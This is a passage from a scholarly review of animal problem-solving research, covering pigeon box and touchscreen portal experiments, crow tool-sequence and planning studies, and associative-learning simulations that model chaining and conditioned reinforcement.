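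Bird 3L is a harder case, because it reached the banana every time, but it seems to have kept both boxes moving until the flat one happened to be in a good place. On its first test, it touched the spiked box early on, then spent nearly all its time with the flat one and climbed it. This met the criteria that Cook and Fowler had set beforehand for evidence of means–end understanding. But the early contact had sent the spiked box to the edge of the arena, out of the way, and the bird then pushed the flat box almost six metres, passing near the banana several times without stopping. On the second test, it spent most of the first two minutes on the spiked box.

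The birds also pushed less accurately than before, which may be the more informative result. With only one box, between 86 and 100 percent of the pushes in successful tests moved it nearer the banana. With two boxes, between 48 and 75 percent of the pushes on the flat box moved it nearer, and a box moving in random directions would get nearer about half the time. The second box did not hide the banana or make the flat box harder to push, so a bird that was pushing the flat box to the banana in order to climb it should have been able to push as accurately as before.

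Cook and Fowler explain the change with the same chain that Epstein used, in which each push towards the banana makes the scene more like the one that prompts climbing. With two equally rewarded boxes in view, the bird switches between them, neither box moves steadily towards the banana, and the cue for climbing appears late or never. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that two rewarded objects seen together for the first time may attract so much pecking and pushing that the bird never starts to climb.

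The bird may have failed to ignore the spiked box because it did not know the box was useless, not because it could not reason about means and ends. The birds had not been allowed to try standing on the blue boxes before the test, so they would have had to judge from the look of the spikes. Cook and Fowler concede that training the birds to stand on the flat blue box might have helped, but reply that the need for such direct experience "is partly the point". That is a fair claim about what pigeons notice unaided, but it leaves open whether a pigeon that knew which box would hold it could use that knowledge to choose.

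That question is hard to test. If trainers teach a bird to stand on the flat box for food, the bird has earned more food with that box than with the spiked one and may prefer it for that reason alone. Trainers could instead let the birds climb on both boxes without food, so that they learn which one supports them while the reward histories stay equal.

The birds could tell the boxes apart, because when Cook and Fowler later rewarded 3L only for moving the spiked box, it learned within a session to leave the flat one alone. Repeated tests without food had not made 3L stop trying, since it solved the single-box problem in 24 seconds after two of them. The small number of birds remains a weakness, and a third pigeon adds almost no evidence because it did very little in its two tests with both boxes and never faced the single box.

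### Steering a figure through portals

Scoring how a pigeon pushes a box around an arena takes two observers and a lot of video. Rodrigues and colleagues moved the problem onto a touchscreen, where a computer records every step. The pigeon steers a small red figure, modelled on Pac-Man, around a grid three squares high and six wide. Pecking the figure brings up small circles around it, and pecking one of the circles moves the figure one square in that direction.

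Training had two parts with different goals, as Epstein's had. In one part the goal was a picture of a banana, and the bird got grain when the figure reached it. The birds learned to steer to the banana from anywhere on the grid and then to go round one or two white blocks. In the other part the goal was a green dot, and the screen contained a pair of portals that carried the figure from one side of the screen to the other. On about 30 percent of trials the dot was on the far side, and only the portal led there. On the rest it was one step away on the near side, and a bird that took the portal had to come back, so the birds were learning when to use the portal as well as how. In the last three sessions their first move was correct on only 61 percent of trials, against 30 percent by chance.

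Five of the eight pigeons dropped out, two while learning to steer to a banana one square away and three because they could not master the blocks. The three that finished, Herriot, Wario and Yoshi, were therefore the best of the group at this game and may not be typical of pigeons.

The pigeons then worked on five new puzzles in a fixed order. In each, the banana was the goal, and both blocks and portals were on the screen. Rodrigues and colleagues counted how many steps each bird took beyond the minimum. A wrong step usually adds two to this count, because the bird has to undo it.

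| Puzzle | Layout | Portals | Minimum steps | Average extra steps, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | A solid barrier cuts the figure off from the banana | Needed | 4 | 4.7 |
| II | The same, with the sides swapped | Needed | 4 | 5.3 |
| III | The same, with another barrier in front of the portal | Needed | 6 | 4.7 |
| IV | The bird can steer round the barrier, and the portals lead away from the banana | Useless | 4 | 16 |
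| V | The portal route and the route round the barrier are equally long | Optional | 5 | 0.7 |

A program that moved the figure at random took about 15 extra steps on average in the simplest training task, with the banana one square away, and about 40 when a single block stood in the way. On the puzzles, the pigeons did far better than such a program and about as well as they had done on mazes with the same minimum number of steps at the end of their barrier training.

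In Puzzle I, the birds had to steer away from the banana and into a portal they had previously used only to reach a green dot. All three solved it, with seven wrong steps in total. Four of those steps led away from both the portal and the banana, which looks more like clumsiness than attraction to the banana. Rodrigues and colleagues report that pecks at the small circles stayed inaccurate even after thousands of trials.

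The wrong steps on the next two puzzles are easier to interpret. On Puzzle II, Herriot moved the figure into a corner partway between the banana and the portal and went back and forth there. After 12 moves and 45 seconds she took the portal, went straight back through it, moved up and down for another 16 seconds, then went through again and on to the banana. On Puzzle III, all three birds first moved towards the banana, which the barrier made unreachable from that side. Wario, who had solved Puzzle II without a wasted step, went as far as the corner nearest the banana before turning round.

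Puzzle IV was the one where the trained tool did not help. Herriot and Wario each took two steps towards the nearest portal, then turned back and reached the banana with eight and six extra steps respectively. Yoshi used the portals eleven times in about four and a half minutes. At one point he made three moves towards the banana, then three back towards the portal. He finished with 34 extra steps.

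The birds' results reversed on their second attempt at the same puzzle. Yoshi, which had used the useless portal the first time, went directly to the banana. Herriot and Wario, which had avoided it, looped through the portals and took 19 and 28 extra steps. Over the whole session, the birds avoided the useless portal on 22 of 29 attempts.

### Two ways to read the portal results

Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that the birds showed insight on Puzzles I to III in the same sense as Epstein's and Köhler's animals, solving each problem in one ordered sequence rather than gradually over many trials. They explain the birds' behavior with three processes already proposed in this literature. Through functional generalization, the birds use the portal for the banana as they did for the green dot. Automatic chaining takes over once the figure leaves the far portal, because it then has a short, clear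 path to the banana, as in the first part of training. Conditioned reinforcement makes the portals themselves attractive, which explains the looping. Rodrigues and colleagues found no evidence that the birds mentally simulated the solution.

On a stricter reading, the birds are responding to two things that attract them, the banana and the portal. Whether this leads to success depends on the layout: a bird attracted to portals will solve the puzzle when the portal is the only way through, and get stuck when the portal leads nowhere useful. When either route will do, it takes the portal, as all three birds did on their first attempt at Puzzle V and on 20 of the 29 attempts in the session. Herriot's shuttling in a corner between the two is what one would expect from a bird attracted to both. Puzzle IV is the only one of the five on which this reading and an understanding of portals predict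 different behaviour, and there the birds did not behave as if they understood.

The stricter reading does not fit all the results. The birds had learned, to some degree, not to use the portal when the dot was on the near side, and they would not have beaten chance at that if they merely liked portals. Herriot and Wario also turned back on their first attempt at Puzzle IV. The birds may have had a rule about when portals are useful, but one too weak to guide them in a new layout after several recent rewards for going through a portal.

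Those recent rewards also complicate the count of first trials. The birds got food at the end of every puzzle, and the first three puzzles all required the portal, so by Puzzle IV each bird had already earned food three times for using a portal to reach a banana. Only the layout of Puzzle IV was new. Strictly, only Puzzle I is a first-trial test of combining portal and banana, which leaves three first trials out of fifteen. Rodrigues and colleagues recognise that rewards during the test may have made the portals more attractive. A cleaner design would give some birds Puzzle IV before the other puzzles.

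The experiment also lacks a comparison group of birds that learned to steer round barriers but never learned about portals. Epstein's comparison birds showed that the box problem needed directed pushing. Without a similar group here, it is hard to say how much portal training contributed to success on Puzzle I, where a bird blocked by a wall might have wandered into a portal and come out next to the banana. Comparing the birds with a random program is a weaker test, because a bird that had learned only to steer would already move more purposefully than the program.

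Rodrigues and colleagues also argue that if the birds had been learning by trial and error, they should have taken fewer extra steps as each puzzle was repeated. The number of extra steps fell significantly on Puzzle V but not on Puzzles I to IV. However, a bird that understood a solution would be expected to repeat it with few extra steps. On later attempts at Puzzle I, which takes four steps, the birds averaged about eight extra, more than on their first attempts. The lack of improvement is good evidence that rewards during the test did not teach the birds how to solve the puzzles, but only weak evidence that they understood them.

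They also suggest that once a bird had looped through the portals on Puzzle IV, it did not use them on later attempts, but their own counts do not support this. Herriot used the portals on three of her ten attempts and the other two birds on two each, so every bird used them again at least once after its first loop.

### The pause before the solution

Epstein and colleagues recall that Köhler treated the pause that sometimes came before a solution as a mark of insight, and their own pigeons also hesitated before they acted. The touchscreen pigeons did not hesitate in this way on Puzzle I. All three pecked within 0.8 seconds, chose a direction within 3.1 seconds, and kept up a steady pace of about one response per second.

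Yoshi and Herriot did pause before their first moves on Puzzle II, for 24 and 15 seconds. Wario finished the whole puzzle in 11 seconds without a mistake, while Herriot took the muddled route described above. If the birds had used the pause to work out the answer, Yoshi and Herriot should have done better than Wario. Three birds are too few to prove much, but these results give no reason to treat a pause as a sign of thought.

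The birds may have started at once because dozens of sessions had taught them to start pecking whenever a maze appeared. Köhler took a pause as a sign of insight, while Rodrigues and colleagues describe the solutions on their puzzles as insightful partly because they came without hesitation. If a pause and its absence can both count as signs of insight, neither is very useful as evidence of it.

### What the word "insight" adds

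Cook and Fowler reject means–end understanding in pigeons, while Rodrigues and colleagues credit pigeons with insight. Both groups nonetheless explain their birds' behaviour in much the same way, by rewards, transfer from one target to another, and chaining. They disagree mainly about whether behaviour explained this way counts as understanding or insight.

Many researchers on animals would say that it does not. The usual definition of insight, which the ethologist William Thorpe gave in 1956, is a new and useful response that appears suddenly and without trial and error. Most people who use this definition take it to exclude associative learning, in which rewards and repeated pairings link situations to actions. On this view, explaining a performance by association shows that it was not insight. Epstein's account of his pigeons was an influential explanation of this kind.

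Shupe argues that this assumption is out of step with research on people. Psychologists who study human insight define it as the sudden arrival of a solution, often after a period of being stuck, with a feeling of "aha". Some think associative processes produce it. One theory of creativity holds that solutions form through chains of association in memory, and people cannot report how an insight came to them, as one would expect if it arose largely through association. Researchers on both humans and animals once assumed that insight was not associative. In the later twentieth century, many of those studying humans began to doubt this, but research on animal insight was then nearly dormant, and researchers kept the old definition when it revived in the 1990s. Shupe concludes that comparative psychologists still assume insight is not associative, although the question remains open.

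Rodrigues and colleagues can therefore call a performance insightful and also explain it by generalization and chaining without contradicting themselves. Shupe does not consider this point decisive, because some researchers on human insight still believe that insight involves more than association.

Shupe's second argument against the term "insight" is stronger. In the example, someone who has recently developed a stoop can no longer reach the pancake mix on the top shelf. After failing on tiptoe, this person thinks about what might help, fetches a chair, stands on it and knocks the box down with a cane. The behaviour is new and sudden, and did not come from trial and error, so it meets Thorpe's definition. But there was no moment of being stuck and no "aha", only ordinary reasoning about what to stand on. A definition based on behaviour alone would class this person as insightful, and arguably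 Epstein's pigeons as well, though the person planned and the pigeons may only have chained, so the label does not distinguish planning from chaining.

Shupe proposes that animal researchers drop "insight" and study means–end reasoning, which by definition goes beyond a direct response to what the animal sees. This is a good question, and the same one Cook and Fowler asked, but the evidence is no easier to get. Shupe expects that most experiments on animal insight can be reinterpreted as experiments on means–end reasoning, but if association can explain the results of an experiment, it can still explain them after the reinterpretation. Any such study still needs a test like the spiked box or the useless portal.

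### Tests still to run

Cook and Fowler predict that if a pigeon pushes the box to wherever food has been most likely, it should be unable to choose between two equally rewarded places in the arena, even when only one is under the banana. They also doubt that a pigeon could walk past a useless box that had earned it food to fetch a useful one farther away. They expect a pigeon that learned to push and to stand in different-looking places to have trouble combining the two skills, which should not happen if it understood the problem. Capuchin monkeys that learned to make a tool in one place and to use one in another had this trouble. Pigeons rarely handle objects with their beaks or feet, unlike parrots and crows, which do so constantly, so Cook and Fowler also wonder whether hanging real food in place of the toy banana would bring out abilities that their artificial task had missed.

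Another way to test whether the sight of the goal guides each push is to hide the goal, as researchers in Finland have done with bumblebees. The University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* describes bees that had learned only that a blue artificial flower meant a reward. When the researchers moved the flower to the ceiling, out of reach, bees rolled a ball underneath it and climbed up. According to the abstract, which Bownds (2026) quotes, bees still succeeded when they could not see the flower as they began to move the ball or while they moved it. The researchers take this as evidence that the bees were acting towards a goal and not following what they saw from moment to moment. Epstein's first pigeons kept looking up at the banana as they pushed, and neither he nor Cook and Fowler hid it from their birds.

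## Crows using tools in stages they cannot see

Epstein's pigeons could see the banana whenever they looked up, and the sight of it could prompt their next action. If an experimenter hides each stage of a problem from the others, the animal loses this kind of cue and has to act on its memory of the next stage or choose blindly. Most of the argument about the crow experiments is over how much memory alone could do.

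New Caledonian crows suit this kind of test because they already make stick tools in the wild and use them to probe tree cavities for grubs.

### Tool sequences in full view

Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2010) gave seven of these crows a three-step problem: free a short stick from a string, use it to get a long stick, and use the long stick to get food. Three birds had practised each step separately, and Discover's *Meet the Genius Bird* reports that all three solved the whole problem on the first try. The other four had never pulled up a tool on a string or used one tool to get another, but they also solved it, some after several attempts. One of them looked at the set-up for less than two minutes and then did everything correctly, according to MindBlog (2010).

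A year earlier, Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, studied such sequences more closely. They put food in one clear tube and four sticks in others, all out of beak's reach, and left a short stick on the table. In the hardest condition, a crow had to use the short stick to get a medium one, the medium one to get the longest, and the longest to get the food. Three of the six crows had previously pulled sticks out of these tubes with their beaks and used them to reach food. All three used one tool to get another from their first trials, and one, Betty, solved the three-tool problem every time. The other three had seen the tubes only when they were empty, and at first they never got the food when it took more than one tool.

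Chaining predicts that difference. For the experienced birds, sticks from those tubes had led to food, so getting one out had probably become rewarding in itself. One of them, Uék, kept pulling sticks out on every trial even when there was no food.

A second experiment was harder to explain by chaining. Three crows, one of them new to the task, worked with wire-mesh frames from which they had never taken a tool. All three probed for tools on their first trial, and each sometimes solved the three-tool problem, though they often chose sticks that were too short. Wimpenny and colleagues concluded that chaining could not account for the new bird's first attempt, but that they had no firm evidence of planning.

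The crows in these studies could see the parts of the problem, and that may matter more than it appears to. In *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010) hung meat from a perch on a 40-centimetre string. To raise it, a bird had to pull up some string, step on it to hold it, and pull again. Three of the first four crows managed this on the first trial, which looks like insight. The experimenters then ran the string through a small hole in a sheet of plywood, so that a bird could see the meat only from directly above. The four birds followed 55.7 percent of their pulls with a step, down from 96.5 percent, and made ten times as many errors. They made errors in 63 percent of their attempts when they had not looked down the hole first, and in 9 percent when they had.

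A crow that understood how pulling and stepping bring up the meat should have kept going without watching it. Taylor and colleagues suggest that seeing the meat come nearer rewards each pull and prompts the next. With only four birds, the smallest p-value their one-tailed test could produce was 0.0625, which is the value they got. Only two of four inexperienced crows solved the problem with a mirror that showed them the meat from the side, compared with one of four without the mirror.

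### A screen with four sides

Gruber and colleagues tried to remove these cues. They tested fourteen wild-caught crows, six in 2017 and eight in 2018, with a wooden screen half a metre square. Three sides of the screen had a large compartment and the fourth had a small one. A crow could see into only one large compartment at a time.

The compartments held two kinds of device. One was a clear horizontal tube from which a crow could extract things with a stick. The other was a clear box with a platform inside that collapsed when a stone fell on it. A bend in the box's entry pipe stopped crows from working it with a stick. Most of the birds had learned in earlier studies which tool worked which device, but they may not have known why. Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?*, found that crows beginning to drop objects onto such a platform ignored the objects'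 weight, so the birds may simply have learned that stones work the box.

The crows then had two stages of training with the screen. In the first, a stick and a stone lay together in one compartment and a device stood in another. The crow had to carry the right tool round to the device, and the birds made 8 errors on average before they passed. In the second, the stick and the stone lay in different compartments, and the average rose to 30.7 errors. Gruber and colleagues think the crows would probably have failed the main experiment without this second stage. None of the birds had ever used one tool to get another.

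### One trial, step by step

In a trial of the first experiment's stick condition, the crow comes in, finds the small compartment empty and has a minute to look round the screen. One side has a tube with a stone in it, another has a tube with a long stick in it, and the third has a platform box baited with meat. The experimenter then puts a short stick in the small compartment. When the crow picks it up, it can see none of the three devices.

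To succeed, the crow has to remember that the meat is in a platform box, that this box needs a stone, and which side the stone was on. It takes the short stick to that side, gets the stone out, carries the stone round to the meat and drops it in.

A crow that responds only to what it sees would carry the stick to the first tube it came to, because it has got food before when it had a stick in its beak and a tube in front of it. The experimenters varied the sides at random, so such a crow would find the stone about half the time. The rest of the time it would find the long stick, which is no use for a platform box, and the experimenters would stop the trial. They also stopped the trial if a crow took the short stick straight to the meat.

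The stone condition reverses this arrangement. The crow starts with a stone and needs the long stick to get meat out of a tube. Dropping the stone into the correct platform box releases the stick. The other platform box holds only another stone.

The second experiment mixed both kinds of trial with a third, the shortcut. In a shortcut trial, the crow started with a stone and the meat was in a platform box, so it could go directly to the food. The other two devices held sticks it did not need. In the third experiment, both devices on the way to the food held the right tool, but the crow could open only one of them with the tool it had. A crow with a stick, for example, had to choose the stone in the tube over the stone in the platform box.

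### What the birds did

A bird passed a condition when it got 16 of 20 trials right.

| Test | Birds tested | Birds that passed | Trials they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, stick | 14 | 11 | Ten within 40, the last in 43 |
| Experiment 1, stone | 14 | 4 | Two within 40, the others in 43 and 46 |
| Experiment 2, mixed | 8 | 4 | 25, 26, 39 and 69 |
| Experiment 3, stick | 3 | 3 | 20 each (18, 17 and 16 correct) |
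| Experiment 3, stone | 3 | 1 | More than 20, within 60 |

Four of the crows that began with the stick condition passed it with no more than five errors. Three others began with the stone condition, failed it over 40 trials, and then passed the stick condition in 22, 23 and 24 trials.

The crows passed more often than guessing would explain. A guessing bird would get at least 16 of a given 20 trials right about six times in a thousand. Trial counts such as 22 and 43 suggest that any 20 trials in a row could qualify, which raises a guesser's chance of passing within 40 trials to about 3.5 percent. Fourteen guessing birds would then produce about 0.5 passes on average. Eleven passes is far more than that, and even the four in the stone condition are unlikely to be the result of guessing.

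Gruber and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results with stones. Holding a stone may take more of a crow's attention, since these birds use sticks in the wild but not stones. Or a stone may be harder to keep in mind as the starting point of a sequence.

### Planning before moving and adjusting on the way

A crow could pass the first experiment without planning its moves in advance. It could pick up the stick, carry it to one compartment, see the wrong tool there and walk on until it saw the stone. Gruber and colleagues call this *online planning*, in which the animal works out its next move while already acting. *These crows can plan three steps ahead to solve problems*, a ScienceAlert article by members of the team, describes it as planning on the fly. In *preplanning*, the animal forms the plan before it starts to move.

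All six birds tested in 2017 passed the stick condition, but the rules that year allowed a crow to inspect one device with a tool in its beak and then go to another. The researchers therefore reanalysed the results without the trials in which a bird had done this. Two birds still scored above chance, Aretha with 12 of 14 remaining trials correct (p = 0.013) and Freddie with 14 of 18 (p = 0.031). However, these are the two best results out of six, and a standard correction for six tests would require each p-value to be below about 0.008, so the reanalysis on its own is suggestive at most.

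The 2018 rules were stricter. If a crow carried a tool to a device, looked and tried to leave, the experimenters stopped the trial and counted it as an error. Under these rules, Triton got 16 of 20 trials right and Saturn got all 20. Saturn's score is the best single piece of evidence in the study because it includes the first trial, when the bird had not yet been rewarded for using one tool to fetch another that it could not see.

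The rule prevents a crow from adjusting during its first choice, but it does not show that the crow had planned the later steps. The meat was in the same compartment on every trial, and a crow that had just obtained a stone could decide then where to take it. Each trial therefore tests one decision made in advance, where to carry the first tool.

### Is the evidence conclusive?

Gruber and colleagues call their results the first conclusive evidence that birds can plan several moves ahead while using tools. The crows' training weakens this claim because it had already taught them something close to the crucial decision. In the second training stage, a device stood in one compartment, the two tools lay in two others, and the crow earned food by going to the compartment with the tool that fitted the device. In Experiment 1, the right first move was again to go to the compartment with the tool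 that fitted the hidden device, but the crow now also had to bring a stick and use it to get that tool out. Saturn combined the practised choice with the practised use of a stick without rehearsal, which is a real combination of separate skills, but a crow could do this without thinking through three moves.

Most of the other birds passed only after many rewarded trials, and the object to fetch stayed the same throughout each condition. A crow could learn over 20 or 30 trials to carry the stick to wherever it had last seen a stone. It would have to remember a place it could not see, but it would not have to think about the meat.

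Experiment 2 deals with that possibility because about a third of its trials were shortcuts. A crow that always fetched the tool it did not have would get at most 14 of 20 trials right. A crow that took every stone straight to the food would do no better, because it would fail all the stone trials. To reach 16, a crow holding a stone had to act differently depending on which device held the meat, and it could not see that device when it chose. Four of eight birds reached 16, which is good evidence that those four kept the hidden goal in mind.

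A crow can keep a goal in mind without planning. Suppose it has learned how much each device is worth to it with each tool. With a stone, a platform box containing meat is worth most, because that pairing has produced meat directly. A platform box containing a stick is worth something too, because sticks have led to meat. A tube is worth nothing. If the crow remembers what is where and goes to the place worth most, it will pass all three types of trial without considering what it will do with the stick once it has it. This is ordinary chaining with remembered cues in place of visible ones, so hiding the stages cannot rule it out. Learning should be slow on this account, because the values have to build up through reward. That fits Triton and Mercury, which took 39 and 69 trials, better than Neptune and Mars, which took 25 and 26. All four had already practised two of the three trial types.

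Gruber and colleagues think that in Experiment 3 the crows spontaneously switched to planning with information they had never needed before, the type of device holding the tool. The three crows did pass the stick condition immediately. But since Experiment 1 they had been getting meat for the same right answer, which was to take the stick to the tube with the stone in it. Only the wrong option had changed, and it was not very tempting, because the crows knew from training that sticks work tubes and not platform boxes. The right answer in the stone condition was also the old one, so it is odd that the crows had so much trouble with it. An animal with a general ability to plan should be able to use it with either tool, and so should one that merely knew which tool fits which device. The failures count against both accounts, unless handling a stone is as distracting as the researchers suspect.

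The crows' memory for what is behind the screen is much less controversial. Povinelli and Henley (2020), who doubt that animals reason about abstract relations, cite the study as evidence that animals can recombine mental representations of what they have perceived and so act intelligently towards goals. They call this a weak form of compositionality, distinct from higher-order reasoning. Crows can also combine physical objects in new ways. In von Bayern, Danel and colleagues (2018), *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, four of eight crows with no relevant training joined short pieces into a pole long enough to reach food. The researchers doubt that trial and error can explain this, but they say the thinking involved remains unclear.

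### Choosing a tool for later

A learned value for each tool would help a crow less if it had to choose a tool long before using it, for a device it had never encountered in that situation. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) tested this in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. They used a version of the *spoon test*, in which an animal or a child chooses one of several objects for a problem it will face later. In the usual version, only one object has ever led to food, so Lind's objection to the ape and raven studies applies. To avoid this, they made each tool right on some trials and wrong on others. The team, which included researchers who had disagreed in print about earlier animal planning studies, registered the design in advance.

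The crows first learned to use a stick for the tube, a stone for the platform box, and a hooked stick for a dispenser that released food when a crow inserted the hook. They then learned a routine with only the tube. A crow saw the baited tube for a minute and moved to the next room. Five minutes later it could choose one item from a tray holding a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a tiny piece of apple. After ten more minutes the door opened and the crow could take its choice back to the tube. On other trials the tube held apple and the tray held meat, so the crow did best to take the meat at once. Four of six birds learned this in 20 to 25 trials.

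In the test, the crow saw the platform box and the dispenser on alternate trials, five of each. It knew the tools and the routine, but the routine had always begun with the tube, so the stone and the hook had been on the tray but had never been the right choice. The test was therefore a held-out combination. A crow that took whichever object had worked best recently would have wrongly chosen the stick every time.

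Neptune chose the right tool on 9 of 10 trials, Triton and Uranus on 7, and Saturn on 3. Guessing among the five objects would average 2. The crows took no interest in the ball or the apple, so Boeckle and colleagues also calculated the odds for three objects, and the same three birds still beat chance. A stricter comparison is with a crow that notices the stick no longer earns a reward and guesses between the stone and the hook. Such a crow would get 7 or more right about 17 percent of the time and 9 or more about 1 percent of the time, so only Neptune's score would stand out. The researchers found no sign that the birds improved during the test, which makes this explanation unlikely, though ten trials are few for detecting improvement.

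The study was also not an independent check on the first one, because all four crows had taken part in the 2018 season of the screen experiments. Neptune and Triton passed both the mixed experiment and the tool-choice test. Uranus passed only the tool-choice test. Saturn failed both, despite having made no errors in the stick condition. Saturn's record is hard to explain if the first task and the later ones draw on the same ability to plan.

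Boeckle and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot completely rule out associative learning. The crows had already practised taking the right tool to a device out of sight, and the test may have required only that they make the same match after a longer wait. Lind had supported the same objection to the ape and raven studies by simulating a learner that only forms associations. In 2021 de Mahy, Esteve and Santariello commented on the crow study in *New test, old problems*. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues replied in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour* (2021) that the critics had overlooked key parts of the thinking the task requires.

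Boeckle and colleagues propose an experiment that bears directly on this. The experimenter shows a crow the platform box, removes or destroys the box while the crow watches, and then offers the tray as usual. A crow that matches tools to the last device it saw should still take the stone, while one that picks the stone because it expects to use it should take food instead. The food would have to be better than a tiny piece of apple, since the birds in the original study never chose the apple, even when they had no use for the tools they took.

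## Simulated animals put through the same experiments

Much of the argument over the crows depends on what an animal that only forms associations would do. To help work this out, researchers program a simulated animal with associative learning rules, give it the same training as the real animal, and count its choices.

If a simulated animal behaves like the real one, its learning rules would have been enough to produce the behavior. This removes one reason for crediting the real animal with planning, but it does not prove that the animal learned by the same rules. A mismatch can show what the rules lack.

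### The chaining model

Psychologists had studied conditioned reinforcement for decades, but their mathematical models of learning from the 1970s and 1980s did not include it. Magnus Enquist, Johan Lind and Stefano Ghirlanda put it back in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (2016).

Their model treats the world as a set of states, such as "drawer shut" or "key in sight". In each state *S* the animal performs one behaviour *B*, which leads to a next state *S′*. Three quantities matter:

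- *u*(*S*) is the inborn value of a state. It is positive for eating, negative for pain, and slightly below zero for neutral states, because time and effort cost something.
- *w*(*S*) is the value a state has acquired from what usually follows it. This is its conditioned reinforcement.
- *v*(*S*,*B*) is the animal's estimate of how good it is to perform *B* in *S*.

The decision rule turns these estimates into probabilities:

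P(*B* in *S*) = exp(β·*v*(*S*,*B*)) / Σ exp(β·*v*(*S*,*B′*))

The sum runs over every behaviour *B′* the animal could perform. β sets how strongly the estimates influence the choice. At β = 0 the animal picks at random, and at a very high β it nearly always picks the behaviour with the highest estimate. At values in between, it favours behaviours with higher estimates but still explores others.

After each step, the animal updates both of its memories:

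Δ*v*(*S*,*B*) = α·[*u*(*S′*) + *w*(*S′*) − *v*(*S*,*B*)]

Δ*w*(*S*) = α·[*u*(*S′*) + *w*(*S′*) − *w*(*S*)]

Here Δ means "change in", and α is the learning rate, a fraction that can differ between the two equations. Each equation moves a stored value part of the way towards the total value of the state that came next. That total comes from *u* if the state was food, and from *w* if it was only something that tends to lead to food. Without *w*, the first equation amounts to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard learning rule from 1972, and can learn only behaviours that are rewarded immediately.

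### Three steps, with numbers

Suppose a monkey has to open a drawer, take out a key and use it to unlock a box of peanuts. Let the peanuts be worth 10 and everything else 0, ignoring small negative values. Let α be 0.5 and all learned values start at 0. The table follows a run of attempts in which the monkey happens to do everything right. The last column gives the chance that it will open the drawer on the next attempt, if β is 0.5 and it has nine other behaviours that it values at 0.

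| After attempt | *w* of "drawer shut" | *w* of "key in sight" | *w* of "key in hand" | Chance of opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10% |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10% |
| 3 | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 | 17% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 9.4 | 35% |
| 5 | 5 | 8.1 | 9.7 | 58% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 10 | 93% |

On the first attempt, only the last step leads to anything of value, so the value of "key in hand" rises from 0 to 5, halfway to 10. On the second, taking the key leads to a state now worth 5, so the value of "key in sight" rises from 0 to 2.5, halfway to 5. The shut drawer gains value on the third attempt. Because the monkey makes no mistakes here, the *v* of each correct behaviour equals the *w* of the state it starts from. If it made mistakes, *w* would also reflect the states those mistakes led to.

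The table leaves out the hard part, getting the peanuts the first time. If any mistake sends the monkey back to the start, an untrained monkey choosing among ten behaviours at each step will get a three-step sequence right about once in 1,000 attempts. For a ten-step sequence, *Sequences and animal intelligence* (Lind and Jon-And, 2025) gives a figure of ten billion attempts.

An animal needs far fewer attempts to learn a sequence if it starts close to the reward. With four steps, ten behaviours and one rewarded trial to learn each action, the formulas that Enquist and colleagues derive give about 10,000 attempts for an animal that always starts at the beginning, about 100 for one that starts at random points, and about 40 for one that always starts at the last step it has not yet learned. Animal trainers use this last arrangement when they teach a sequence from the end backwards.

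Training the skills separately helps even more. Suppose the monkey has earned food for opening empty drawers and, in other sessions, for taking a key off a table and unlocking the box. Each behaviour now has a value of about 10. When the monkey first faces a key inside a closed drawer, it picks the right behaviour 94 percent of the time at each step and completes all three steps without error 84 percent of the time. It would pass a first-trial test even though nothing in its memory connects the drawer with the peanuts.

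That result depends on the monkey treating the new drawer like the old ones and the key in the drawer like the key on the table. The basic model assumes that an animal always recognises which state it is in, and a state it has never met has no learned value. Enquist and colleagues also give a version based on sensory features, which could carry learned values over to similar scenes.

Their longest example is nut cracking by wild chimpanzees, a sequence of five behaviours. Young chimpanzees try about 40 different things with nuts and stones, which makes roughly 100 million possible sequences. The simulated chimpanzee learned to crack nuts in about 1,500 attempts, with some help. It had a 1 percent chance of starting with an open nut stolen from its mother, and three out of four mistakes did not set it back. Its success seemed sudden, emerging within about 100 attempts, but the underlying values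 had been growing all along, so a sudden improvement in behaviour is poor evidence of a sudden change in what the animal knows.

### A mistake that chaining predicts

Planning and chaining both predict success, so errors can better distinguish them. Enquist and colleagues simulated a 1980 experiment in which Patricia Cronin let pigeons peck a red or a green light. Pecking red brought food a minute later, and pecking green brought none. When a white light filled the minute after either choice, the pigeons pecked red and green equally often. When yellow followed red and blue followed green, they learned to peck red about 95 percent of the time.

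Cronin then gave a third group a misleading order of colors. Pecking red brought yellow, then blue, then food, while pecking green brought blue, then yellow, then nothing. These pigeons chose green about 90 percent of the time and so missed most of the food.

The model reproduces this mistake. Blue gains value because it comes just before food, and pecking green produces blue at once. A pigeon that took into account where each colour finally led would have pecked red. The simulation came long after the result, and Cronin had already suggested the explanation, so this was not a prediction. The simulation also depends on the assumption that pigeons cannot tell an early blue light from a late one. Still, it is hard to think of a planning account that would produce a 90 percent preference for the wrong light.

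The model is less persuasive when its settings change to suit the case. Two animal trainers, the Brelands, taught a raccoon to trade a token for food, but it later began to hold on to the token. To reproduce this, Enquist and colleagues set β at 3 for keeping the token and at 1 for everything else. They argue that evolution builds in such biases, since holding on to food usually benefits a raccoon. But they let any setting depend on the situation, and a model that flexible could fit almost anything.

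### Apes saving tools and ravens choosing tokens

Lind simulated two well-known planning studies using the same settings for both. In the first, from 2006, Mulcahy and Call taught orangutans and bonobos to get a reward by inserting a tube into an apparatus, or by using a hook to reach a bottle. They then blocked the way to the apparatus and let each ape choose among four objects, only one of which would work. The ape spent an hour in a waiting room, or 14 hours in one experiment, before it could return and use the object it had chosen.

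Kabadayi and Osvath ran a similar study with ravens in 2017. The ravens learned to drop a stone into an apparatus and to hand a bottle cap to a person in exchange for food. They also spent five minutes with objects that earned them nothing. In the tests they chose one object and usually had to wait 15 minutes or 17 hours to use it. Two of the experiments added a small piece of food to the choices, so a raven had to pass up a snack to earn a better reward with the tool or token.

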